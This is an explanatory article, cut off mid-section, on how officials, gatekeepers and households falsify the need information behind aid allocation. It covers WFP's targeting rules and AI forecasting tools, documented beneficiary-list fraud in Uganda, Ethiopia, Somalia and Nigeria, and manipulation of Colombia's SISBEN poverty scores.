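# Manipulation of need information in automated resource allocation

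## What is a need signal, and how does an automated allocator use it?

Manipulation of need information is the deliberate falsification of the evidence that governments, aid agencies and computer systems use to share out scarce resources. An aid agency without enough food for everyone has to choose which places, and which families within them, to help first. It cannot observe hunger directly, so it relies on headcounts, interviews, poverty scores and lists of names, supplied by people who often gain or lose by what they report. The same problem arises when welfare ministries pay cash benefits and when programs divide time on a shared computer among users who each state how much they need.

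A need signal is any information that an allocator treats as evidence of how much someone needs a resource, such as a mother's statement that her children ate once yesterday. The allocator is the person, formula or AI system that decides who gets how much. It could be an officer who splits a grain shipment among five camps or a language model that grades written requests for help. The information usually passes through an intermediary, meaning anyone who can alter it before it reaches the allocator, such as a camp manager who counts the tents.

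The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food agency and the world's largest humanitarian organisation, allocates aid under severe shortage. In the countries where it works, the number of people facing acute food insecurity rose from 135 million in 2019 to over 319 million in 2025, according to an evaluation of its targeting (WFP, 2026). In October 2025 its plans, already cut below the full scale of need, still lacked 66 percent of their funding, so a place on one of its recipient lists is valuable.

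### From one household to a delivery

Suppose the rains fail and a family of six goes hungry in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. Under the World Food Programme's (WFP's) procedure, the family's hunger can enter the agency's records through a sample survey, which estimates how hungry a whole region is, and through a register of the people who will receive food.

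The survey starts with an interview about what the household ate over the previous seven days. Ong, in *WFP launches HungerMap Live*, described call centres that collect such information by phone every day. The answers go into a Food Consumption Score, which reflects how varied the diet is, how often the household eats and how nutritious the foods are. Kopp, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring*, explain that the published figure for each state or province in Nigeria and Chad is the share of households surveyed over a rolling 90-day window whose score falls below a set level. In a sample of 400, a family that understates its meals can move the regional figure by only a quarter of a percentage point. An interviewer, or enumerator, who invents 40 of the 400 interviews can move it by up to ten points.

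Each entry on the register comes with a ration. WFP's *Targeting and Registration in Emergency Contexts* (2025) divides the work into four steps: targeting, which selects the communities and households to help; registration, which records who they are; deduplication, which searches the register for people who appear more than once; and distribution. In Somalia, WFP keeps these steps separate, and someone can falsify the record at each one.

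Community-based methods are WFP's most common way of choosing households for general food aid, so a local committee probably decides whether the family qualifies. An elder on the committee can leave the family out and include a cousin instead. An enumerator from a partner organisation then records names, ages and household size, and can list nine people in a household of six. This process produces the beneficiary list, the register of people or households entitled to receive the resource. The list may contain ghost beneficiaries, who are listed recipients who do not exist, are dead or absent, or never applied. For example, the family's grandfather might still be listed a year after his funeral. A search for duplicate names would not find him because he appears only once.

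An official then adds up the lists to get the district total, and can raise it without changing any names. Sometimes the total is set before the list is made. WFP's evaluation found that the agency often decides how many people to assist when it first chooses areas, and then has little incentive to revise the number because it has already set budgets, bought food and signed agreements with partners. A headcount inflated at this stage can remain even after the names are corrected.

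A formula or a staff member converts the total into tonnes of food, and trucks carry it to a distribution point. A storekeeper can sign for 500 sacks when 450 arrive. Partner staff can mark the family as served when it got half a ration or nothing.

Intermediaries have the most room to manipulate need information where WFP's own staff cannot go. There, WFP accepts lists that local actors compile, with remote validation, and notes that biometric registration is often impossible. It also warns that governments, de facto authorities and local gatekeepers may manipulate beneficiary lists, and officials and gatekeepers have done so on a large scale. In some places the evaluation examined, partners worked with little oversight, and community consultations had no safeguards against elite capture, in which local notables steer aid to their own circle.

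### How a rule turns signals into rations

A threshold rule gives a fixed benefit to everyone on one side of a cutoff score. For example, a programme might pay $60 a month to every household scoring 0.5 or more and nothing to the rest. In symbols, household *i* with score *s<sub>i</sub>* receives benefit *b* if *s<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the cutoff, and zero otherwise.

Many programmes get the score from a proxy means test, a formula that estimates poverty from things that are easy to observe, such as housing, assets and schooling. An earth floor, five children and no adult who finished primary school would together mark a household as poor. According to *Key Elements for PMT Methods*, the method is widespread because many developing countries have large informal populations and no direct data on what people earn or spend. WFP developed a proxy means test for Jordan with the UN refugee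 agency and the World Bank.

Machine learning is used at the same point. WFP's *Using ROC Curves for Targeting Analysis* (2025), a guidance note for targeting staff, describes models that score each household from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be vulnerable. The model may be a scorecard that adds up weighted traits, a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes) or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Staff then choose the cutoff. A lower cutoff reaches more hungry households, but it also includes more comfortable ones and costs more. WFP treats the choice as a programme decision that has to reflect aims, principles and budget. In Malawi, the agency trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same data to distinguish households with an admission to a nutrition rehabilitation unit from households without one. Both performed well,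 the random forest slightly better. However, a hungry household that never reached a unit may be recorded as having no nutritional stress, which weakens this evidence.

WFP keeps measures of recent hunger out of these scores. WFP's *Targeting Advisory* (2025) rejects using them to choose households because they capture temporary conditions, shift with the season and recent aid, and are unreliable for any single household. It favors stable traits such as demographics and access to resources. Some of these traits are also harder to lie about, since a visitor can see the floor and count the children who are at home but can't check what the family ate several days ago.

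A proportional rule divides a fixed supply in proportion to reported need. If the supply is *S* and district *i* reports *r<sub>i</sub>* hungry people, the district receives *S* × *r<sub>i</sub>* / *R*, where *R* is the sum of all the reports. Suppose 1,000 tonnes are available for three districts that report 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 people. They get 500, 300 and 200 tonnes. If the first district reports 75,000 instead, it gets 600, and the other two drop to 240 and 160. Even a small exaggeration increases a district's share, at the expense of districts that report honestly. Under a threshold rule, exaggerating helps only if it moves someone across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a household that raises its score from 0.48 to 0.50 gets the whole benefit, while a household already at 0.90 gains nothing by exaggerating.

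WFP's ration cuts come close to a proportional rule. When money runs short, the agency has generally shrunk rations or shortened the period of aid, sometimes while also dropping people from the caseload. WFP's evaluation reports that 80 percent of its general food rations fell short of nutritional needs in 2024, down from more than 90 percent in 2023. Under a proportional rule, each ghost on the list reduces real recipients' rations. If 100 tonnes are split among 10,000 names, each gets 10 kilograms, but if 1,000 of the names are ghosts, the 9,000 real recipients could have had 11.1 kilograms each.

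Operations usually combine the two rules. WFP commonly selects areas at phase 3 or above on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that ends in famine, and then shares out its available aid within those areas. Its strategic plan for 2026–2029 aims to give better rations to fewer people. This makes the cutoff, and therefore the signals of households near it, more important.

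Any allocation rule produces some errors. An inclusion error is giving aid to someone who does not qualify, such as a prosperous trader on a food list. An exclusion error is failing to give aid to someone who does, such as the family of six after the elder struck it off. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) separates design errors, which come from bad criteria, from implementation errors, which come from applying the criteria badly. In its worked example of implementation errors, a programme assists 900 of 1,000 eligible households and another 350 that are not eligible. The exclusion error is 10 percent (100 of the 1,000 eligible households), and the inclusion error is 28 percent (350 of the 1,250 assisted). WFP names list manipulation and undue influence among the threats behind implementation errors, and calls for a full investigation when inclusion error is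 very high and exclusion error is low.

These measures can miss false information in the register. If a family of six is registered as nine, an office that checks recipients against the register finds no error. Only a new interview or a visit can reveal the discrepancy. WFP's note gives 5 to 20 percent as the usual range for design errors, but the agency does not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors, so the range is probably based on limited data.

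### False signals and stolen food

An elder who adds a ghost (a nonexistent recipient) to the list deceives the allocator, so WFP sends food to the wrong person. If an armed group seizes a truck on its way to Burhakaba, the food is lost even though WFP's information and decision were correct. The seizure is diversion, which means resources reaching someone other than the intended recipient before, during or after delivery. The two problems need different remedies, because a more accurate poverty score would not protect the truck and an escort would not keep ghosts off the list.

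In practice, false need signals and diversion reinforce each other. When a ration is assigned to a nonexistent person, no recipient will complain if it is stolen, so padding a list is a convenient way to create a surplus to sell. False names can also hide theft, because a storekeeper who has sold 50 sacks must show that people collected them. If planners then use those distribution records for the next round, the false collections become a need signal. WFP recommends separating duties among its partners, but in a district that its staff cannot enter, one local organisation may end up compiling the list, handing out the food and receiving the complaints.

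### WFP's automated tools in 2026

WFP's most visible AI system, HungerMap Live, assesses areas rather than individual households. WFP launched it in January 2020 to monitor food security in more than 90 countries and to estimate hunger where survey data were missing. According to WFP, version 2.0, released in April 2026, covers more than 50 countries and forecasts food needs in 16 hunger hotspots, with modelling support from Google.

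*In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, reports that staff used the platform's AI tools to identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, then provided food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Six million Somalis face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP can reach one in ten of the people in need. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in the country, said the platform "helps us to prioritise with stronger evidence". It does not replace assessment on the ground. The forecast is a need signal, and staff still decide who gets aid. The story relies on WFP's own account and does not compare the response with what the office would have done without the forecast.

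How much local actors can influence the forecast depends on who produces each input. The list of inputs below draws on WFP's description of version 2.0, Kopp and colleagues, and WFP's *Hunger Map LIVE* (2021), a presentation on the earlier model.

| Input | Who produces it | Can local actors influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, vegetation, night-time light | Mostly satellite operators | Practically no |
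| Inflation, exchange rates, GDP | National authorities and markets | A district official cannot; a government can misstate or withhold official figures |
| Local food prices | Price monitors in markets | Yes, through traders and monitors |
| Conflict events and deaths | ACLED, a database of political violence | Partly, by hiding or exaggerating incidents |
| Household survey answers | Respondents and enumerators | Yes |
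| IPC phases, government-validated statistics | Analysts and governments | Yes, mainly at national level, including by blocking data collection |

Survey answers are among the inputs most open to local influence, and they also matter a great deal for accuracy. In WFP's tests, the earlier model explained 71 percent of the variation in insufficient food consumption when it had a past survey figure for the area. Without that figure, it explained 48 percent, and its average error rose from about 8 to 11.5 percentage points. An allocator that relied only on satellite data and exchange rates would be very hard to manipulate from inside a district, but it would be less accurate.

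Kopp and colleagues tested XGBoost, the type of model that WFP uses operationally, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. For regions withheld from its training, its predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. But the ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time did so only 25 percent of the time in Nigeria and 19 percent in Chad. The researchers built those ranges themselves by resampling the data, so the result doesn't show how reliable HungerMap's own forecasts are. It is still a good reason not to treat a gap between a forecast and a local report as proof that somebody lied.

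Other WFP tools are used later in the process. allAfrica's *5 Innovations Transforming How WFP Delivers Food Assistance* (2026), a reprint of a WFP article, describes SCOUT, an AI tool that helps staff decide where to buy, store and send food and that saved $6.2 million in 18 months. Building Blocks, a blockchain ledger, lets agencies see what aid each person has already received. People Portal lets people register themselves, as 2 million did in Gaza in 2025. Self-registration doesn't rely on a local list-maker, so WFP has to check what claimants say about themselves. In Sudan, where 6.7 million people had registered online by March 2025, WFP combined self-registration with GPS checks, bank identity checks and anomaly-detection software.

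The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that WFP's household interviews, on which the forecasts rely, fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. In some places, agencies have disbanded enumerator networks that took years to build. Smaller samples give each remaining interviewer more influence over the results. Forty invented interviews can move a regional figure by ten percentage points in a sample of 400, and by twenty in a sample of 200.

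## How have officials and local gatekeepers falsified beneficiary lists?

A false name on a beneficiary list does more direct damage than an invented survey interview because someone can use it to collect a ration. In Uganda, Ethiopia and Somalia, aid agencies relied on lists compiled by governments or camp managers, and investigators in each country found many false or doubtful entries. They had much more trouble establishing who had made those entries and whether they meant to steal.

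### Uganda, 2018

Uganda's Office of the Prime Minister registers refugees. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid the government $14.6 million between 2015 and 2017 to set up and run the registration system, according to The EastAfrican's *UN audit unearths more rot in Uganda refugee program*. UNHCR and its partners needed the data to plan and distribute aid, but the office withheld it from UNHCR for almost three years, until the start of 2018, as The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reported from a UN audit. Aid workers told Kristof Titeca, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, that senior officials had even threatened to abandon the country's liberal refugee policies if UNHCR pushed too hard for access (The African Mirror, *Who paid the price for Uganda’s refugee fraud scandal (and who didn’t)?*).

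Uganda's refugee register grew fastest when officials had the least time to check it. In 2016 and 2017 an average of 2,000 refugees a day entered the country, most of them fleeing the war in South Sudan, and for several days up to 8,000 a day arrived. The government opened as many as nine settlements in a very short time, according to a joint statement by UNHCR and the Office of the Prime Minister (UNHCR, 2018). Officials could add invented people to the settlements' lists. Families could also register the same child several times, because the system did not record the fingerprints of children under five.

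In June 2017 Uganda hosted a summit to raise money for refugees. A few months later, *Uganda's ghost refugees* (Musoke) reports, a whistleblower told donors that senior officials in the Office of the Prime Minister were conspiring with UNHCR and WFP staff to report too many refugees and steal the surplus. Hilary Onek, the minister responsible for refugees, later said that in one case officials had reported 16,000 people when only 9,000 existed, received supplies for all 16,000, and were stealing the excess.

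Aid workers had already complained of inflated numbers for more than a year, and WFP and major donors questioned the figures during 2017. In February 2018 UNHCR (2018) announced that the prime minister had opened an investigation, after reports of faked food-delivery documents and bribes for services that should have been free. The government suspended its commissioner for refugees and three other officials. The South China Morning Post reported that they had allegedly created fake names in the settlements.

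From March to October 2018 the government and UNHCR recounted every refugee. More than 400 staff at over 68 sites recorded each person's photograph, fingerprints and irises, according to UNHCR (2018). The recount cost about $11 million, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The register held 1,444,856 people on 1 March, and the teams did not find 352,643 of them, or 24 percent. The usual comparison of 1.4 million with 1.15 million understates this gap because the new total of 1,154,352 includes 62,139 refugees who arrived during the recount.

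| What the recount found | People |
|---|---|
| Relatives did not know where the person was | 158,533 |
| Relatives said the person had gone home | 34,174 |
| Registered more than once | 9,481 |
| Dead | 3,931 |
| Ugandan citizens | 1,489 |
| File closed, no clear figure for the reason | 47,882 |
| Not accounted for | 97,153 |
| **Total missing** | **352,643** |

The sixth and seventh figures are what remains after subtracting the absences for which UNHCR and the government itemised reasons. Proven double registrations make up less than 3 percent of the missing. People whose relatives could not say where they were, together with those nobody could account for, make up 73 percent. The count does not separate refugees who moved to Kampala from refugees whom officials invented, since neither came to be fingerprinted. Some evidence suggests false entries, as 40 percent of the absentees whom relatives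 reported were children aged 3 to 12, and staff at the recount saw that some families had registered the same children repeatedly.

Partway through the recount, two ministers and UNHCR's representative in Uganda offered an innocent explanation in Daily Monitor's *We found inflated refugee numbers but we know why*. They cited the speed of the influx, double and triple registration, and refugees' freedom to move around the country. In Nakivale, a long-established settlement in the southwest, the count fell by 9 percent, from 104,180 to 94,331. In Imvepi, which took in South Sudanese refugees, it fell by 58 percent, from 127,325 to 53,856. An overwhelmed registration system would produce that pattern, but so would theft, because inventing refugees is easiest where thousands of strangers are arriving and nobody is checking.

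Departures explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. The ministers' article reported no sign of large-scale return to South Sudan. By November, UNHCR and the government had information that about 80,000 people might have gone back in recent months. Even if all of them were on the old register, and relatives had reported only the 34,174 in the table, more than 200,000 people would still be unaccounted for. Some may have been refugees in towns, who received no aid and so had little reason to attend.

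The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services concluded in an audit published in November 2018 that UNHCR had known about the weaknesses in registration "at all levels and for a number of years", and that its failure to use its funding to get access to the data was a major weakness. The auditors found 72 possible ghost civil servants, whose allowances came to $283,000 a year. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees*, the audit made the most recommendations of 907 since 2013. Press reports often quote its estimate that UNHCR mishandled between $44 million and $214 million. Those sums cover overspending, poor procurement and careless contracts, and nobody has published an estimate of what ghost refugees cost.

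Whether anyone inflated the register on purpose is still disputed. In mid-2018 the government and UNHCR said the discrepancies did not appear deliberate, according to the Daily Monitor. That is hard to reconcile with Onek's remarks about stolen supplies. The courts have not settled the question. They convicted an IT assistant of money laundering, sent two camp managers to prison and barred a third from public office for ten years, but Titeca found no mention of inflated refugee numbers in the investigators' case files. The commissioner denied wrongdoing and never stood trial.

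The evidence of intent is much stronger for a smaller fraud in 2022. That March, WFP's software flagged odd household sizes on a cash list for one settlement, according to an internal audit (WFP 2023). UNHCR then analysed its records for all refugees, and the agencies found more than 6,000 false identities in three settlements, most of them registered without birth certificates as births in existing households. In a New Humanitarian story carried by The Observer, aid officials said that registration workers commonly took bribes from refugees to enlarge their households on paper, so both sides gained. The Office of the Prime Minister moved to dismiss 14 workers and referred them for criminal investigation. The story also reports that officials fabricated 300,000 ghost refugees in the earlier scandal, but the 2018 recount is not enough to prove this.

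In June 2026 Ugandan investigators arrested a later commissioner for refugees, five other officials and an alleged go-between on suspicion of extorting money from refugees during registration (Etukuri, 2026, *Six officers arrested by IGG over refugee scandal were under probe*). In July prosecutors charged the commissioner and an IT officer with abuse of office, and a magistrate remanded them in custody (Eagle Online, 2026). This kind of scheme doesn't require fictitious refugees, because real people pay to be registered.

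### Ethiopia, 2023

About 20 million Ethiopians, a sixth of the population, depended on food aid in 2023, and their government insisted on controlling the lists of recipients. WFP registers people itself in many countries, but in Ethiopia it worked until early 2023 from long handwritten lists supplied by the central and regional governments, five aid workers told Reuters (Paravicini and Stecklow, 2024, *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted*).

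One aid worker said the authorities would hand over about 100,000 names, and when typists hired by WFP put them into spreadsheets, thousands of duplicates would appear. The worker suspected that the authorities repeated names to skim the extra food. Other aid workers and diplomats said officials had added hundreds of thousands of questionable names over the years. A former official in Tigray, the northern region where a civil war ended in November 2022, said government workers often inflated the numbers and kept the extra grain (*Once starved by war, millions of Ethiopians go hungry again*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times).

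Sightings of diverted grain exposed the scheme. In March 2021, two aid workers in the Tigrayan town of Adigrat watched people load sacks of donated American grain onto vehicles and donkey carts instead of handing them to families. UN workers and diplomats told Reuters that WFP received such warnings and did little because it feared the government would let fewer aid trucks into Tigray. The Ethiopian relief agency denied that the government would have done this. In March 2023, an employee of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the largest donor of food aid, saw a truck full of USAID grain driving through the town of Sheraro, away from the camp that was expecting it. The employee and several colleagues followed it.

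Over the next two months USAID staff visited 63 flour mills and markets in seven regions. They photographed mills full of donated wheat. One mill manager told them the mill processed enough of this wheat for the Ethiopian army to feed 20,000 soldiers a month. Shipping records showed that the Tigrayan army, the other side in the war, had sent a different mill about 3,000 tons of wheat in USAID sacks. USAID's preliminary findings described diversion on an "industrial level" that reached both armies.

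Food stolen in one Tigrayan town could have fed 134,000 people for a month. Tigray's investigators put the region's losses at more than 7,000 tons of wheat and 215,000 litres of oil, and identified 186 suspects. Reuters calculated that the wheat would have fed more than 450,000 people for a month. No comparable total exists for the whole country, and a senior USAID official said the exact amount might never be known.

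These figures measure stolen food, but not how much of it was diverted using false names, since soldiers also looted aid and some families sold their rations. The best evidence that false names contributed is a statement by WFP's country director at the time, who told the agency's investigators that the government had inflated the beneficiary numbers and that the whole problem of diversion was linked to this.

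WFP's inspector general reached a milder conclusion in a confidential report on Tigray in January 2024. He confirmed that Ethiopian and Tigrayan officials had inflated the lists, which led WFP to send too much food, but found too little evidence that they had done so to steal. He attributed the diversion mainly to recipients, who sold part of their rations or registered their families more than once. The Ethiopian relief agency denied any "systemic intent" to inflate lists, while the Tigrayan government said it could not rule out that lists were sometimes inflated. Both governments denied that their armies had received diverted food, though the Tigrayan government added that recipients often "contributed" to its army.

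Household sales could plausibly explain the sacks on market stalls, but they are a poor explanation for the wheat at the mills. Reuters' estimate implies a ration of about 15.5 kilograms of wheat per person per month, so the 3,000 tons in the Tigrayan army's shipping records equal a month's wheat for about 190,000 people. Gathering that much from hungry families would have required organised buying or seizure on a very large scale. USAID did report that racketeers were manipulating hungry people into selling their food. WFP also had a stake in the findings of its own report, which cleared its staff. USAID's account, however, comes from a preliminary investigation, and by October 2024 neither agency had published its results or named suspects.

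Reform did not end the abuse of lists. In February 2026 the USAID Office of Inspector General published a fraud alert, *Ethiopia* (2026), after receiving numerous reports from several regions. Community leaders in Oromia, Afar and Tigray demanded money from people as a condition of joining aid programmes, sometimes on the pretence that it was for political or holiday funds. Staff of the organisations running the programmes were reportedly sometimes present. According to other reports, eligible people were removed during checks of the lists and replaced with ineligible people who were asked for bribes.

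Replacing eligible people with ineligible ones is harder to detect than adding fictitious names. Suppose a village has 1,000 eligible people on its list and a leader replaces 100 of them with ineligible people who paid for a place. An inspector who recounts the village will find 1,000 living people with valid names, and the food delivered will match the food received. Yet the exclusion and inclusion errors are both 10 percent. To detect the fraud, the inspector would have to judge whether each person is poor enough, or find the 100 people who were removed. The alert contains allegations but no estimate of how many people lost their places.

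### Somalia, 2023

At the end of 2024 about 3.1 million Somalis were living displaced by drought, flood and war. Private individuals run many of their camps, often on land that they rent, and aid agencies commonly rely on them to register residents. Somalis and aid workers call these people gatekeepers, a term for those who stand between aid agencies and recipients and seek to profit from the aid. Some researchers apply the word only to camp managers, while others include local officials, staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and UN contractors who work with them. U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a 2026 review by an anti-corruption research centre, collects the evidence and notes that some managers also act out of sympathy for the residents.

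Gatekeepers add their relatives to beneficiary lists, register members of dominant clans and turn away members of minority groups who are in need. They also list ghost households and collect the aid that agencies send for them. Researchers have reported entire fake camps across southern Somalia. A 2015 study described gatekeepers who moved displaced families from place to place to skew needs assessments. In such a case the families are real, hungry and present when the assessors arrive, so an identity check would find nothing wrong, even though the information about where they live is false.

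A confidential UN investigation found that landowners, clan leaders, police and other local authorities in Somalia were taxing displaced people on the aid they received, and threatening to arrest them, beat them or cut off their aid if they refused to pay. Lynch (2023) first reported the findings in *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia*, on the development news site Devex. The UN Secretary-General commissioned the investigation, which was carried out by UN bodies and an independent audit firm, after the response to the 2022 drought, when WFP's budget for Somalia rose from $270 million to $1.27 billion in one year.

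The investigators sampled 55 camps and found evidence of diversion at every one. If the camps were a random sample, this is strong evidence that diversion was close to universal. If 90 percent of Somali camps had diversion, the chance of finding it at all 55 would be only 0.3 percent. The finding does not measure how much money went missing at each camp. The independent assessment called diversion after delivery "widespread and systemic", but the UN bodies were more cautious about its scale, and the report remains secret.

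Majid and Thomas, in a 2024 study that U4 summarises, interviewed people in Mogadishu and Baidoa about what they call a business model, in which the camp owner claims up to half of each family's cash or vouchers. In their example, the owner spends 10 percent of the aid on rent for the land and 10 percent on security, gives 10 percent to employees of the local authority, an NGO or the UN, and keeps 20 percent as profit. Another study found that gatekeepers in camps in Galkaio, a city further north, took a third and local government actors another third. The chairman of one village relief committee took much less, $3 from each payment of $55.

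These payments are diversion, but they also give the camp owner a reason to falsify the list. In the business model, each real family on the list brings the owner $20 in profit from a $100 transfer. A ghost family brings far more, because it has no living costs and nobody has to share the $50 with it. The owner could keep as much as $90 after paying officials their usual $10. Ten ghost families could therefore bring the owner as much profit as 45 real ones.

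WFP commissioned a new register of camps near Baidoa, which listed 45 percent fewer households in need than the previous one. U4 treats this as possible evidence of ghosts, though the number would also fall if real households were no longer in need. Individual cases vary greatly in size. In 2025 the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, investigated two allegations of ghost recipients in its cash programme and confirmed one, which had cost about $870.

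The larger dispute is whether the payments are extortion or rent. The UN's country team holds that they almost always involve coercion, such as threats of eviction, arrest or removal from the list, and the independent assessment found widespread complaints from people forced to pay. Research across parts of the country also found that some gatekeepers withheld food from women, or threatened to evict them, to obtain sex. Another researcher, Bryld, argues that most payments are closer to rent. Neither the state nor the aid agencies built formal camps, so private individuals rented land, provided water, shelter and security, and expect a return. On this view, families who got poor value would move to another camp. Majid and Thomas found that some camp residents considered the payments a reasonable price for access to aid, while others called them extortion and said they faced reprisals if they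 complained.

The best test of whether these payments are rent is probably how freely a family can leave. A tenant who dislikes the rent can move, but a family that leaves the camp where it is registered may lose its aid along with its shelter. It also matters who receives the money. A family might willingly pay for rent and security, but a share also goes to employees of the local authority, an NGO or the UN, whose work is supposed to be free to recipients. In Galkaio, the local authorities' share was as large as what the family kept. So part of the money may be rent, but not all of it.

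Majid and Thomas consider a clan-based model even more widespread than the business model. In it, local officials, community leaders and NGOs compete to steer aid towards their own groups. Some Somalis see this as fair because clan members share resources, and a relative who does not need food this year may need it next year. Gatekeepers who act this way may not regard a list that favours their relatives as false, but it still misleads an agency that asked for the hungriest households. New lists also come under this pressure. During one WFP trial of a better way to choose recipients, security personnel threatened to stop the registration unless it included them or their relatives.

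### Nigeria, 2023

Auditors in Nigeria could not determine whether a beneficiary list was false. The National Cash Transfer Office reported that in 2023 it had paid 33.75 billion naira to about 3.3 million poor households and individuals in 35 states, or roughly 10,200 naira each, but its vouchers lacked full details of the recipients. The auditors asked for the statement from Remita, the payment platform, which would have shown whether the people paid were on the national register of the poor. The office's accounts staff refused to let them see it, according to *Cash Transfer Office Cannot Identify 'Beneficiaries' of N33.75 Billion Disbursement* (allAfrica, October 2026), a report by a Nigerian journalism centre.

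The Auditor-General warned that the money might have gone to ineligible or fictitious people, and recommended that the programme's manager account for it and recover it. The office answered none of the audit's eight queries, which covered 76.24 billion naira. All 3.3 million payments could still have reached real, poor people, since the audit shows only that the office could not or would not prove that they did. This lack of proof affects the whole programme, whereas the doubt in Uganda concerned a quarter of the register.

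### Who gains from a longer list, and who can complain

In the three refugee and food aid cases, the people who reported need also stood to gain from overstating it. A Ugandan official could sell supplies meant for people who did not exist, and a Somali camp owner took a share of every payment. Some extra names had other causes. The rush of arrivals in Uganda would have produced duplicates even under honest officials, and some Ethiopian and Ugandan families inflated the lists themselves. But someone who earns money from each extra name has little reason to look for duplicates, so honest mistakes that lengthen the list tend to go uncorrected.

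Agencies and donors were slow to correct the lists partly because the governments that kept them had leverage. Uganda could threaten to abandon policies that UNHCR held up as a model for the world, and WFP feared for its trucks in Ethiopia. Ordinary residents may also gain from a padded list. When WFP's trial in Somalia removed ghost households and the volume of aid fell, community members lost trust in the leaders who had kept the old list, and the leaders said they felt humiliated.

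Recipients who lose out have good reason to stay silent, because whoever can add a name to the list can usually remove one. The reports behind the February 2026 alert describe Ethiopian community leaders and programme staff who threatened to remove people from the lists if they reported fraud, and Somali gatekeepers make the same threat. If a family in Mogadishu hands over half of a $100 transfer, a complaint might win back that $50, but the family could also lose the $50 it still receives, and perhaps its shelter. Complaining is worth the risk only if success is more likely than retaliation. In a 2025 evaluation of aid to Somalia, 65 percent of the people who had used a complaints channel said they never received a response.

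Some aid workers in Somalia also fear that reporting diversion will lead donors to cut aid or will damage their own careers. A lack of complaints from a camp is therefore very weak evidence that its beneficiary list has not been falsified.

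## What happens when people learn the scoring rule?

A poverty formula makes it harder for local elders or officials to favor their relatives. Adding a relative's name to a list is no longer enough, because the relative also has to look poor on paper, which is hard to arrange without knowing which answers count. In Colombia, the government explained its formula to local officials, and from the following year scores clustered just on the qualifying side of the cutoff.

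### Colombia's poverty census

In the early 1990s Colombia adopted a proxy means test, known as SISBEN, to decide who should get public benefits. Between 1994 and 2003 municipal staff took a questionnaire door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, a wider range of help such as housing improvements and food for the elderly. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to interview and processed its own data.

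Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million urban records from this census. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the distribution of scores had been fairly smooth across the cutoff of 47. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

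The web appendix to *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* gives the formula, which adds up points for 14 items. Suppose a family of five has two earners, both self-employed without social security, and the better paid of them left secondary school early. They live in a three-room brick house with a cement floor, a zinc roof, piped water, a sewer connection and rubbish collection. They own a television and a refrigerator, and their income per head is 0.3 of the minimum wage. They score 50.3, too high for the insurance. Claiming an income below 0.15 of the minimum wage takes off 2.2 points and hiding the appliances takes off another 2.1, which brings them to 46.0, low enough to qualify. An interviewer in the house would see that the floor is cement, but a clerk at the town hall can record it as dirt, which alone takes off 3.7 points and brings the family to 46.6, also low enough.

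Clerks or their superiors seem to have done this on a large scale. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose points in all four parts of the formula (education, housing, demographics and utilities) matched those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. In the places and months where such matches were most common, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with 50 percent of people in a national survey from 1993, before officials used the answers to decide who got benefits. Officials recorded 91 percent of the suspicious interviews after 1997.

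In the most extreme case, a municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records listed the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Neighbours copying each other's answers could not have produced this, and an interviewer selling good answers would have had trouble hiding it from the supervisor.

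Whoever altered the records usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the final score. When Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the formula, they got almost the same scores, with the same break at 47. Only a few officials forged scores more crudely. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all of them below the cutoff, and 14,354 families, most of them in eight municipalities, had scores made up entirely of zeros. Recalculating every score would therefore have caught these forgeries but missed nearly all the other manipulation.

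Winning local elections was a possible motive for the manipulation. Before 1998, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around mayoral elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, interviews no longer bunched around elections and the break appeared. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous winning margin had been 18 percentage points narrower. Camacho and Conover found no such link in two six-month periods further from the vote. Mayors could not run for consecutive terms, but they could help their party or prepare to run for another office.

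Camacho and Conover also tested explanations other than manipulation. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and a simulation of all of them shows no jump at 47. Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2 percent in 1999, which made more families poor, but national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, show no break. The mix of richer and poorer areas that municipalities visited hardly changed, which suggests they had not become much better at finding poor neighbourhoods. A recession or better targeting would also push the whole distribution towards lower scores, rather than produce a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff in the year after officials got the pamphlet.

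By one rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of them may well have been poor enough to deserve the insurance, since families scoring 50 are not well off. But altering the records let officials decide which families near the cutoff qualified, a power the formula should have taken from them.

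### What households do on their own

Families also game the rules without help from officials. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombians who hid their possessions or borrowed other people's children for the interview. The best data on households acting alone come from Georgia and Indonesia, and in both countries the distortion was much smaller.

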